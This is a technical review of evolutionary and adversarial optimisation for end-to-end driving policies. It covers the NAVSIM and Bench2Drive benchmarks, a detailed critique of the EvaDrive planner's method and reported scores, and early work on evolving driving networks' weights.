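# Evolutionary and adversarial policy optimisation for end-to-end driving policies

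## Driving policies, scenarios and three ways to optimise

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that learns, as a single system, to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and pedal commands. Researchers optimise these policies with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, score them, and make new candidates from the better ones. They also use adversarial methods, which set one optimiser against another, either to make a vehicle crash or to improve its driving. Both approaches are also applied to the traffic situations that test the policies. Gradient-based optimisation, the standard method in deep learning, is an alternative to both and is often combined with them.

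### From sensors to a path

*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 270 papers and traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a small network steered using a camera and a laser range finder. A policy on the NAVSIM benchmark, described below, can now use eight cameras, the combined output of five lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser pulses), the car's own speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The output is typically a path covering several seconds, given as a list of future positions and headings. A separate controller works out the steering, throttle and brake commands needed to follow it. Other policies output those commands directly, and Chen and colleagues saw no clear difference in performance between the two designs.

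In a conventional, modular system, a perception module passes boxes around cars and pedestrians to a prediction module, which passes forecasts to a planner. Engineers can inspect each module's output, but each module has its own target, such as detection accuracy, rather than safe driving, and errors accumulate from one module to the next. An end-to-end network passes learned features along instead of finished boxes. It can still have distinct stages, as in UniAD, a much-used baseline with stages for mapping, tracking and motion forecasting. Chen and colleagues require an end-to-end system to be fully differentiable, so that one can compute how a tiny change to any weight or pixel would alter the plan. Training and some attacks rely on this calculation.

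Many experiments on "driving policies" use no camera. The planner receives the exact position and speed of every object from the simulator or an annotated dataset. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, works this way, and *iPad* (2025) lists it alongside camera-based networks, marking its perception as perfect. A crash by such a planner exposes bad planning but not perception failures, such as a network missing a pedestrian in the rain, so the results only partly carry over to camera-based policies.

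Most end-to-end policies learn by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ sees a recorded situation $s$, proposes an action, and pays a loss $\ell$ for its distance from the action $a$ that the expert took, averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),a)\big]$$

The policy can learn only what the expert shows. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a physical wheel and pedals and pressed buttons to record commands. The driver kept below 60 km/h and ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a network can't learn to stop at a red light from those recordings.

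Behaviour cloning also treats each recorded moment as independent of the others, although in driving each decision affects what follows. A small steering error puts the car somewhere the expert never was, which makes the next decision worse, and the errors compound. Chen and colleagues classify this as covariate shift, and one remedy is to collect situations that the policy itself gets into and train on those too. Reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts and learns from a reward, addresses the problem more directly. But in the 2024 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues knew of no policy trained end to end by reinforcement learning alone that matched imitation. They suspected that the gradients from reinforcement learning were too weak to train deep perception networks. It worked better for fine-tuning networks that had already learned by imitation, or with planners that had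 privileged information from the simulator.

### Testing a policy

Open-loop evaluation replays a recorded drive and compares the policy's planned path with the one the human took. It takes little compute and needs no simulator. However, it counts a safe late merge as an error if the human merged early, and it doesn't test how the policy handles the consequences of its own mistakes. On nuScenes, a popular dataset in which about 75% of scenarios are trivial straight driving, networks that ignore the cameras and extrapolate the car's own motion have reached top scores. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions change what it sees next. For safety, this is nearly always done in a simulator.

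The usual simulator is CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released as open source with configurable sensors, weather and town layouts. On top of it Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, built what has become the default closed-loop benchmark: 220 short routes, each with a safety-critical situation from one of 44 types. Its driving score takes the percentage of each route that the car completes, multiplies it by a penalty factor for every infraction, and averages over routes:

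$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives penalty factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits another car and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The success rate is stricter because it counts only routes that the car completes without any infraction.

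These driving scores are not always comparable, because two protocols are in use and one of them includes penalties for slow driving in the score. Hydra-NeXt gets 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under the other. The benchmark's default controller is a worse problem. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it replaced the policy's own steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. With this replacement switched off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of VAD, another standard baseline, barely changed. A dummy policy that ignored every sensor and drove at constant speed towards the route points scored 48.57 under the default controller, so a driving score in the low fifties on that subset is weak evidence that a network can drive.

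### NAVSIM and the PDMS

NAVSIM sits between the two kinds of test. The policy sees real sensor data once, at the start of a scene, and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path among other road users, who repeat their recorded motion whatever the car does. Its score is the PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), which *NAVSIM* (2024) defines for each scene, with weights of 5, 5 and 2, as

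$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route divided by a safe upper estimate from PDM-Closed. TTC is 0 if the time to collision, calculated by projecting the car forward at constant velocity, falls below a threshold at any step, and 1 otherwise. C depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

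Suppose a car turning right behind a cyclist covers 20 metres where PDM-Closed could safely cover 25. Its EP is 0.8, and if it gets full marks on everything else, the scene scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If the car had closed in on the cyclist too fast, TTC would be 0 and the score would be 6/12, or 0.50. If it had touched the cyclist, the score would be 0 no matter how smooth the turn was.

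NAVSIM averages these scene scores and reports the result out of 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that applying the formula to the averaged columns of a results table does not give the correct PDMS. For TransFuser, a camera-and-lidar network, the published averages give about 80.1, but the actual PDMS is 84.0. This is probably because a scene with a crash often has other poor subscores too, and multiplying the averages counts that scene more than once.

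Holding speed and heading constant scores 20.6 on the standard test scenes, and a network that knows only the car's own motion and its navigation goal scores 65.6. Human drivers score 94.8, losing points mostly on progress, which is measured against the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. That planner scores 89.1. Camera-only networks have since passed it, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for one trained with extra simulated data. This result shows only that the network's four-second plans do about as well as human ones against traffic that cannot react, which falls short of showing human-level driving.

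*NAVSIM* tested 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners and found that PDMS correlated with closed-loop scores better than displacement from the human path did. However, all of those planners received object positions. For end-to-end policies, the best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who matched published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results for only eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and driving score. Displacement error showed no significant correlation with driving score across seven methods. Some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive, for example, came third of eight on PDMS and fifth on driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is a little odd because the protocol behind those figures moves slow driving into a separate efficiency measure.

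A second version of the benchmark adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping to the score, and restarts the policy from shifted positions to test whether it recovers. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes one further change, which removes the penalty for an infraction that the human driver also committed. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### What to vary, and which signal to follow

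An optimiser in this field can change four things: the policy's weights, the choice among candidate paths that the policy proposes (with the weights fixed), the sensor input, for example by altering pixels, and the scenario. A scenario consists of the road layout, the weather and the behaviour of other road users over a stretch of time. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sorts scenario parameters into five layers: road geometry, traffic signs, temporary roadworks, moving objects, and weather and light. The optimiser searches a range of values for a parameter, such as 10 to 20 m/s, and picks a single value, such as 15 m/s, for each test that the simulator runs.

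The optimiser also needs a signal that tells it which changes help. Backpropagation supplies the most precise one. It applies the chain rule backwards through the network and yields the slope of a loss with respect to every weight, or every pixel. Training moves the weights downhill. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and move the image uphill, and the standard recipe for that is projected gradient descent:

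$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\pi_\theta(x_k), y)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the altered image after $k$ steps, $y$ the correct output and $L$ the error. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, so that the change stays small. (The method is called descent because raising $L$ is the same as lowering $-L$.) It requires access to the network's internals and a loss with a usable slope. PDMS meets the second requirement poorly because most of its terms are steps that stay flat and then drop to zero.

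The policy gradient gets around this by never differentiating the score. The policy chooses actions at random according to its own probabilities, the simulator returns a total reward $R$, and the update raises the probability of the actions that preceded high reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the action and situation at time $t$. If braking before a crossing led to good outcomes more often than coasting did, braking becomes more likely. Backpropagation still runs through the policy, but the simulator can be any program that returns a number. The gradient estimate is noisy because it is hard to tell from one episode which of its hundreds of actions mattered, so the method needs a great many episodes.

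Evolutionary selection needs no gradient anywhere. It requires only a fitness, the score by which it ranks the candidates in a population $P_k$:

$$P_{k+1} = \mathrm{vary}\big(\mathrm{select}(P_k,\ \mathrm{fitness})\big)$$

Suppose each candidate is a scenario with three numbers: a pedestrian's walking speed, the moment she steps off the kerb, and the density of the fog. The closer the car comes to her, the higher the scenario's fitness. The algorithm simulates, say, fifty scenarios, keeps the ten fittest, mixes their numbers, adds small random changes and simulates again. The same loop can evolve a network's weights. Each evaluation requires a full simulation, and the search gets harder as the number of parameters grows, which is a reason to evolve a dozen scenario parameters rather than a million pixels.

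### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In one usage, the adversary wants the vehicle to fail. Zhong and colleagues use "attack" only for tampering by a malicious party with camera images, road signs, GPS signals or the car's internal state, and they object that most of the time no such party exists in the real world. This objection applies less to simulated drivers that an optimiser tunes to cause crashes, because they can represent bad luck as well as malice.

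The other usage comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples, a critic learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that the critic classifies as real. For driving, the real samples are expert drives, and Chen and colleagues describe imitation methods that take their reward from such a critic. This contest is used to improve the policy and does not involve hostile road users in the simulation.

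The phrase "evolutionary adversarial policy optimization" comes from the title of the EvaDrive paper by Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025). They use "adversarial" to refer to a contest between a path generator and a learned critic, not to hostile traffic. They fit the critic to simulator measurements of each path, so it does more than distinguish expert from generated driving.

The table classifies each family of methods by what it varies and the signal it follows. The last column shows what access to the driving policy each family needs.

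| Family of methods | What it varies | Update signal | Access to the driving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The policy's weights | Backpropagated gradient | Full |
| Reinforcement learning of a policy | The policy's weights | Policy gradient, or a learned estimate of future reward | Full |
| Evolved policies | Weights, reward terms or plans | Evolutionary selection | Can set the evolved part; no gradients |
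| Path selection with a learned critic, as by Jiao and colleagues | Candidate paths and, in training, the generator's weights | Selection among scored paths, plus feedback from the critic | Full |
| Evolutionary scenario search | Road, weather and traffic parameters | Evolutionary selection | Behaviour only |
| Adversarial drivers | The weights of another road user's policy | Policy gradient | Behaviour only |
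| White-box perturbation attacks | The sensor input | Backpropagated gradient | Full |
| Black-box perturbation attacks | The sensor input | Evolutionary selection, or a gradient borrowed from a substitute network | Outputs only |

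## EvaDrive: Pareto selection and a learned critic

EvaDrive is a camera-based planner that Jiao and colleagues, from Xiaomi's electric-car company, Tsinghua University and five other institutions, released in August 2025. It proposes 64 paths, scores them on several objectives, keeps those with the best trade-offs and uses them to propose 64 new ones. On NAVSIM it reached a PDMS of 94.9, just above human drivers' 94.8.

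Jiao and colleagues chose this loop because earlier planners generated and scored candidate paths only once, so the scores never influenced later candidates. They also object to the common reinforcement learning practice of adding safety, comfort and progress into a single reward, because the total hides each path's trade-offs among them.

### From rough paths to refined ones

EvaDrive takes three camera images (left, front and right) and the car's own state as input. ResNet34, a small standard image network, converts the images into features. Its weights stay frozen and training changes only the planning part, so EvaDrive is end-to-end in a looser sense than a policy whose parts are all trained together. A second small network turns the car's state into 64 rough paths, each a list of positions and headings.

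The next stage, which Jiao and colleagues call the autoregressive stage, makes each path coherent in time. It uses attention, an operation that lets each point on a path draw on the image features, the car's recent motion and earlier points. A mask hides later points, so the network can learn, for example, that a car slows down before it turns.

A diffusion stage follows. Diffusion models learn to recover clean data from noisy data, usually over many small steps. EvaDrive mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the features $A$ of the paths,

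$$\tilde{A} = \alpha_t A + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions. A decoder that can also use the image features then removes the noise in a single step. Jiao and colleagues attribute this shortcut to the earlier stage, which gives the decoder plausible paths to start from.

Both stages help, and their order matters. The planner scores 83.1 PDMS with neither stage, 85.6 with only the autoregressive stage, 87.0 with only the diffusion stage, and 88.1 with both. Reversing their order lowers the score to 85.9, which is worse than diffusion alone.

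### Sorting paths without weights

The critic, a two-layer network, condenses the features of each refined path into one vector and gives the path a separate score for each objective. The paper's appendix matches the objectives to the five parts of the PDMS: collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. The separate scores let EvaDrive compare paths without first deciding how to weigh progress against safety.

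One path dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the paths that no other path dominates. Here are four paths with made-up scores on two objectives:

| Path | Safety | Progress | Number of paths that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1 (B) |
| D | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |

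EvaDrive finds the front with fast non-dominated sorting, a routine best known from NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. For each path, the routine counts the paths that dominate it and lists the paths it dominates. A, B and D have a count of zero, so they form the first front. The routine then removes them, lowers the counts of the paths they dominated, and collects the paths whose counts are now zero as the next front, which here contains only C. It repeats this until no paths remain, but EvaDrive uses only the first front for guidance.

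Picking one path from the front requires a preference. With a weight $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on progress, the totals are

$$S_A = 0.60 + 0.35w, \qquad S_B = 0.80 + 0.10w, \qquad S_D = 0.95 - 0.25w.$$

A wins if $w$ is above 0.80, D wins if it is below about 0.43, and B wins in between. C never wins, because B beats it at every weighting.

Reducing several objectives to one number in this way is called scalarisation, and it is known to miss some options on the Pareto front. Suppose a scene offers only A, D and a compromise E at (0.80, 0.75). Neither A nor D dominates E, so E is on the front, but no value of $w$ selects it. At $w = 0.6$, for instance, A gets 0.81, D gets 0.80 and E gets 0.78. A planner that always follows a weighted sum would drive either cautiously or fast in this scene, never in between. The best argument for Pareto selection is that it keeps E available.

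A front can contain several nearly identical paths. Crowding distance, also from NSGA-II, measures how isolated each path is. The standard method sorts the front by each objective in turn, divides the gap between a path's two neighbours by the full range of that objective, and adds up the results. The paths at either end of the front get an infinite distance so that selection keeps them.

Suppose the front also held a path F at (0.91, 0.79), almost a copy of B. On safety, F's neighbours are B and A, which gives 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. On progress they are A and B, which gives 0.20/0.35 = 0.57. F's distance is therefore 0.77. B's distance is 1.30, down from 2 without F. Jiao and colleagues don't spell out their formula, but they report average distances of up to 12.3. In the standard form with five objectives, the distance for a path away from the ends cannot exceed 5, so they presumably scale the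 distance differently or replace the infinite distances at the ends with a large number.

EvaDrive then draws a few members of the front at random, favouring the isolated ones. An ordinary random draw would block training, because a small change in the scores has no gradual effect on which path comes out. The Gumbel-Softmax trick gets around this. It adds a random number $g_j$ to a value $\ell_j$ that grows with the path's crowding distance, and turns the sums into weights:

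$$y_j = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\ell_k + g_k)/T\big)}$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on one path, so the result is close to a real draw, but gradients can still be backpropagated through it. The algorithm in the appendix works this way. In the main text, EvaDrive instead samples the front uniformly, which would make F as likely as B. Jiao and colleagues don't reconcile the two versions.

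The sampled paths go back to the start of the planner, which encodes them along with the car's state and produces 64 new candidates. After the last round, EvaDrive outputs one path from the final set.

### The contest between planner and critic

The adversarial part of the title concerns training. Jiao and colleagues took it from *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) by Cheng and colleagues, a method for language models in which the model and the network that scores its answers train against each other. In EvaDrive the planner has weights $\theta$, the critic has weights $\phi$, and $r_\phi^{(i)}$ is the critic's score on objective $i$:

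$$\min_\phi \max_\theta \; \sum_{i} w_i \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi^{(i)}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r_\phi^{(i)}(s,a)\big] \Big)$$

The bracketed term is the average score of the planner's paths minus the average score of human paths. The planner is trained to raise this difference and the critic to lower it, as in a generative adversarial network.

The planner trains for five epochs (passes through the data), then the critic trains for five, and this cycle runs three times, for 30 epochs in total. The planner trains by policy gradient, with the critic's weighted score as the reward. Its loss also has a term for imitating the expert, a penalty for candidates that resemble one another, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy. The critic's loss has a term that ties its scores to simulator measurements of each path.

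The simulator term can conflict with the adversarial term. Human drivers average 87.5 on progress in NAVSIM, while the best version of EvaDrive averages 93.9. The simulator measurements therefore push the critic to score EvaDrive's paths higher on progress, while the adversarial term pushes it to score the human paths higher. Jiao and colleagues don't discuss which effect is stronger.

Alternating in blocks may also have a drawback, because a critic learns to judge the kind of path it has seen. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on DriveSTA, a planner that also generates 64 candidates, refines them and picks one with a learned scorer. When choosing among unrefined paths, a scorer trained on unrefined paths reached 94.42 PDMS, against 93.86 for one trained on refined paths. Among refined paths, the scorer trained on refined paths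 did better (94.72 against 93.53). EvaDrive keeps its critic fixed for five epochs while the planner changes. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from retraining the critic on the planner's current output, which would not require an adversarial loss.

### How much of this is evolution

EvaDrive keeps a population of candidate paths for each scene, ranks them by fitness and breeds from the fitter ones. It discards the population once the car has its plan, so selection in one scene can affect later scenes only through the network's weights, which EvaDrive trains with gradients. An evolutionary algorithm that acted on the policy itself would instead keep a population of networks or weight vectors.

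EvaDrive's variation step is also unusual because a trained network generates new paths from the selected ones instead of mixing parents. The diffusion noise is the only random change. At the default setting of two rounds, the search takes exactly one step from parents to offspring. "Evolutionary" is a defensible term for the selection step, but it implies a longer search than EvaDrive performs.

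Although EvaDrive is described as adversarial, its critic never controls another car or alters a camera image, and the hazards on Bench2Drive follow scripts that nobody has tuned against EvaDrive. EvaDrive's scores are therefore no evidence that it would withstand hostile drivers or manipulated images.

### Results

Jiao and colleagues built the system up one component at a time and measured each version on NAVSIM:

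| Version | PDMS | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic imitation learning | 83.1 | |
| With the two-stage generator | 88.1 | 5.0 |
| With a separate score for each objective | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| With more than one round | 93.7 | 2.0 |
| With Pareto guidance | 94.2 | 0.5 |
| With the adversarial critic | 94.9 | 0.7 |

Pareto guidance and the adversarial critic, which give the paper its title, account for 1.2 of the 11.8 points. Most of the improvement comes from a better path generator and from scoring the objectives separately. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the components were added, so the gains of 0.5 and 0.7 could have been different in another order.

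They may not even be distinguishable from noise. Jiao and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no confidence intervals. A separate table in their appendix lists EvaDrive without the adversarial critic or Pareto guidance at 93.5, while the matching row above has 93.7. For scale, Rao and colleagues resampled the 44 drives behind the test scenes and calculated an interval of 0.62 to 2.42 for a 1.5-point gain between two versions of DriveSTA. The uncertainty in EvaDrive's comparisons could be smaller or larger, but half a point is weak evidence without an interval.

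More rounds do not keep helping:

| Rounds | PDMS | Time per plan | Average paths on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1 | 45 ms | |
| 2 | 94.9 | 69 ms | 8.5 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 104 ms | 6.1 |
| 4 | 93.6 | 145 ms | 3.2 |

By the fourth round, the front has shrunk to about three paths, and most of the gain over a single round is lost. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to candidates growing too similar, too much attention to local detail, and errors accumulating across rounds. Loss of diversity is a common problem in evolutionary algorithms, where a population can converge before finding a good solution. The critic may also contribute, because each round selects paths with high predicted scores and so favours those the critic overrates. Comparing the critic's scores with the simulator's after each round would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

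*EvoAD* (2026) describes a planner that avoids this decline. It starts from an existing network's choice of path and corrects it over several rounds, using stored feedback on earlier plans. Its score rises from 90.58 after one round to 92.61 after two and 93.36 after five. Because it repairs a single path instead of regenerating a population, shrinking diversity affects it less, but its final score is lower than EvaDrive's.

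The PDMS of 94.9 comes from an "aggressive" version of EvaDrive, whose weights $w_i$ favour progress. The score is 94.2 with equal weights and 93.5 with weights that favour safety. The choice of weights therefore changes the PDMS by up to 1.4 points, more than the combined effect of Pareto guidance and the adversarial critic. The aggressive version makes more progress than human drivers, but it leaves the drivable area in 1.5% of scenes (about 180 of the 12,146 in the test set) and has a collision score of 98.9. Human drivers score 100 on both drivable-area compliance and collisions.

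In closed-loop evaluation on Bench2Drive, EvaDrive's driving score of 64.96 is nearly the same as the 65.02 of DriveTransformer, the strongest earlier network in Jiao and colleagues' comparison. Its success rate is higher, at 40.45% against 35.01%, or about 12 more of the 220 routes. EvaDrive therefore finishes more routes without an infraction but does worse on the rest, averaging about 41 points against DriveTransformer's 46 if every clean route counts as 100. Jiao and colleagues also mention a perfect controller, which would follow each planned path exactly. If they used it in the test and not only to score training paths, the comparison is biased in EvaDrive's favour.

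On the second version of NAVSIM, EvaDrive scores 86.3, just ahead of the 86.0 of DriveSuprim, a planner that narrows a large fixed set of paths down to one. DriveSuprim used a larger image network for that score, and it gets 83.1 with the same ResNet34 as EvaDrive. EvaDrive does poorly on extended comfort, which measures whether successive plans agree with each other. It scores 55.9, against 77.9 for the larger DriveSuprim and 90.1 for human drivers. A car following such plans would keep changing how hard it brakes or steers. Part of the cause could well be that EvaDrive uses new noise and a new random draw from the Pareto front for every plan, though nobody has tested that on EvaDrive.

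### Learning the weights

Jiao and colleagues first tried learning the objective weights during training and got a PDMS of 87.2. The collision score fell to 89.3 and the drivable-area score to 90.1. They explain that the model shifted weight towards objectives where the loss was easy to reduce and neglected safety, which requires harder changes to the path. They then set the weights by hand.

The failure was predictable, because a weighted sum whose weights add up to one is largest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring objective. If comfort is at 1.00 and progress at 0.80, moving weight from progress to comfort raises the total without any change in the driving, and nothing in the loss prevents this. It is less clear why comfort and progress also fell, to 91.7 and 76.5, if those were the objectives the model favoured.

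### Problems in the paper

Only the step that picks guidance paths between rounds is "scalarization-free", the term Jiao and colleagues apply to EvaDrive. The planner is trained on the gradient of a weighted sum, which the paper presents under a heading that includes the words "weighted scalarization". In the earlier example, training would push the planner towards A or D even though selection kept E. Choosing one final path also requires some way to rank the paths on the front.

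The main text and the appendix give the critic's loss with opposite signs. In the main text, the update lowers the scores of generated paths and raises those of expert paths, as adversarial training requires. In the appendix, the generated paths have a minus sign and the expert paths a plus sign. If a generated path scores 0.6 and an expert path scores 0.9, the main text's loss is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and widening the gap lowers it further. The appendix's loss is +0.3, and lowering it means closing the gap and then reversing it, which would train the critic to score generated paths higher than expert ones. This is most likely a typing error, but implementing the appendix literally would produce a different algorithm.

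The hand-set weights for the aggressive style are 0.2 on ego progress and 0.1 on comfort in the results table, but 0.4 and 0.2 in the text. The table also lists both "safety" and "collision avoidance" as objectives, with no explanation of how they differ.

The 5.0-point lead over DriveSuprim claimed in the abstract is over the ResNet34 version, which scores 89.9. This comparison is fair because EvaDrive uses the same image network. DriveSuprim scores 93.5 with ViT-L, a much larger image network, so EvaDrive's lead over the best version of DriveSuprim is 1.4 points.

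Jiao and colleagues also claim a 0.9-point lead over TrajHF, a planner fine-tuned on human feedback, for which they list a PDMS of 94.0. But in their table, TrajHF has the same five sub-scores as DriveSuprim with ViT-L: 98.6, 98.6, 91.3, 95.5 and 100. A copying error is a far more likely explanation than coincidence, although two planners could share these averages and still differ in total, since the PDMS is calculated from individual scenes. *Driving on Registers* lists the same sub-scores for DriveSuprim, but lower ones for TrajHF, from a different version that scores 87.6. The 0.9-point lead is therefore calculated from a row that is probably wrong in part.

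Some of EvaDrive's own totals are impossible. In any scene, the collision and drivable-area factors can only reduce the weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. The mean PDMS therefore cannot exceed that weighted average of the column means. For the learned weights the limit is

$$\frac{5 \times 76.5 + 5 \times 88.2 + 2 \times 91.7}{12} = 83.9,$$

yet the table has 87.2. A version with 128 candidates has 94.85, where its sub-scores allow at most 94.3. And the standard aggressive setup with 64 candidates appears in three tables with practically the same total but different sub-scores, including drivable-area scores of 98.5, 97.9 and 96.3. None of this proves that the 94.9 is wrong, and the sub-scores in the main results table are compatible with it. It does mean that small differences between rows of the appendix deserve little trust.

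### Which score picked the final path?

A more serious doubt is whether EvaDrive's headline score of 94.9 follows NAVSIM's protocol. The supplement to *Driving on Registers*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, lists it under "Best-of-N scores", for which researchers score every candidate with the benchmark's ground truth and submit the best one. The supplement notes that this does not follow the protocol. The restriction makes sense because a car on the road cannot know the true score of a path it has not yet driven.

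The practice inflates results by about three points for two planners built on vision-language models. With best-of-N selection, AutoVLA goes from 89.1 to 92.1 and DriveVLA-W0 from 90.2 to 93.0. If EvaDrive's score included a similar gain, its PDMS without that gain would be around 92.

The EvaDrive paper is unclear about whether the final path is selected using true simulator measurements or the critic's predictions. Its algorithm selects the path "based on $R_{drive}$ evaluation", but Jiao and colleagues use $R_{drive}$ for both. They don't link to code that could show which is used.

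Two observations favour EvaDrive, because they fit a learned choice of path better than a ground-truth one. First, its score of 94.9 looks low for a planner that selects using ground truth. When Rao and colleagues picked the candidate that actually scored best out of DriveSTA's 64 in each scene, the average was about 99.8, compared with 95.1 for the choice of its learned scorer. Even without their new training targets, the best of 64 averaged 99.3. Second, EvaDrive's score stayed the same when Jiao and colleagues doubled the candidates from 64 to 128, although the best path in a larger pool should usually be better. Ground-truth selection remains possible, since EvaDrive's candidates may be so similar by the second round that even perfect selection gains little.

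The same DriveSTA numbers show that planners of this type lose points mostly because the scorer fails to pick the excellent path that the generator nearly always produces. Better selection could add almost five points, while better candidates could add less than one. This supports Jiao and colleagues' decision to focus on the critic, but it gives little reason to preserve a diverse front.

### NAVSIM in 2026

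*Driving on Registers* still cited EvaDrive as a preprint, and Rao and colleagues leave it out of their comparison table. Several camera-based planners have since passed its score. The table shows the leading results on the standard test scenes that Rao and colleagues and *TerraTransfer++* (2026) report, with EvaDrive for comparison:

| Planner | PDMS | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSTA-Scale | 95.6 | NAVSIM and simulated scenes |
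| FPD-Drive-Pro | 95.5 | NAVSIM and additional scenes |
| TerraTransfer++ | 95.5 | No human demonstrations |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | No human demonstrations |
| DriveSTA | 95.1 | NAVSIM scenes only |
| EvaDrive | 94.9, selection method unclear | NAVSIM scenes |
| Human drivers | 94.8 | |

DriveSTA arguably uses more evolutionary search than EvaDrive, although Rao and colleagues don't describe it that way. For each training scene, a program bends the recorded human path sideways and lengthwise and scores every variant in simulation. It tries at least 3,072 variants per scene, in batches of 64. A quarter of each batch is spread widely, and the rest are placed near the variants that have scored best so far. The planner then trains on up to 32 good and clearly different paths instead of a single human one. In 55% of the scenes with such paths, at least one of them outscores the human driver.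 Because the search runs before the car drives, it can legitimately use true scores and continue for as many rounds as necessary.

Better perception would add little to scores on this test. *TerraTransfer++* reports scores of 95.8 and 95.9 for two planners that receive the true state of the scene, only 0.3 and 0.4 points above its camera-based network. That network also shows how planners now beat humans on the PDMS. It scores 96.9 on progress, compared with 87.5 for humans, but only 92.2 on time to collision, where humans score 100.

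Published scores on the second version of NAVSIM are also not all comparable, because some predate the working filter for infractions that the human driver also committed. *CLOVER* (2026) marks the two kinds of score separately. *AutoDrive-P^3* (2026) gives human drivers 90.3 without this filter and 94.5 with it, and TransFuser 76.7 and 84.0. EvaDrive's table uses 90.3 and 76.7, so its own 86.3 is an unfiltered score and is not comparable with WA-JEPA's 91.7, the best filtered result on the same scenes in Rao and colleagues' comparison.

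DriveSTA-Scale, the planner with the highest PDMS, drives only modestly well when its decisions affect what happens next. Rao and colleagues ran it on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, where it had the best averages of the planners they compared but completed an average of 56.1% of the route.

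## Evolving a policy's weights, rewards and plans

EvaDrive applies selection to candidate paths and uses gradients to train the network that proposes them. Researchers have also applied evolution to the driver more directly, by evolving the driving network's weights, evolving the reward from which a network learns to drive, or searching for each plan using a simulation to evaluate candidates.

### Weights

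The obvious way to evolve a network is to treat every weight as a gene. In *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues considered this infeasible for networks with tens of thousands of weights, and a network that reads camera images can easily have more. Yet in a companion paper, *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (2013), they evolved networks with over a million weights that drove a car around a track in TORCS, a racing simulator, using only images from the driver's viewpoint. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this in TORCS before. Competition entries normally received a small set of ready-made features instead of images.

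They managed it by evolving a compressed description of the weights. Each candidate is a list of frequency coefficients, which an inverse Fourier-type transform expands into weight matrices. With a cosine transform, for example, the weight in row $j$ and column $k$ of an $N \times N$ matrix would be

$$W_{jk} = \sum_{u,v} c_{uv} \cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)u}{2N} \cos\frac{\pi(2k+1)v}{2N}$$

with $j$ and $k$ counted from zero. Suppose $N$ is 1,000 and the search uses only the 25 coefficients with $u$ and $v$ from 0 to 4. Evolution then has to find 25 numbers instead of a million, and a larger matrix would not add any. The coefficient $c_{00}$ shifts all the weights together, and the others add waves across the matrix, so a single mutation changes nearly every weight in a coordinated way. The drawback is that a few slow waves can produce only smooth matrices. That suits images, where neighbouring pixels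 usually show the same thing, but it rules out networks that need sharp jumps from one weight to the next.

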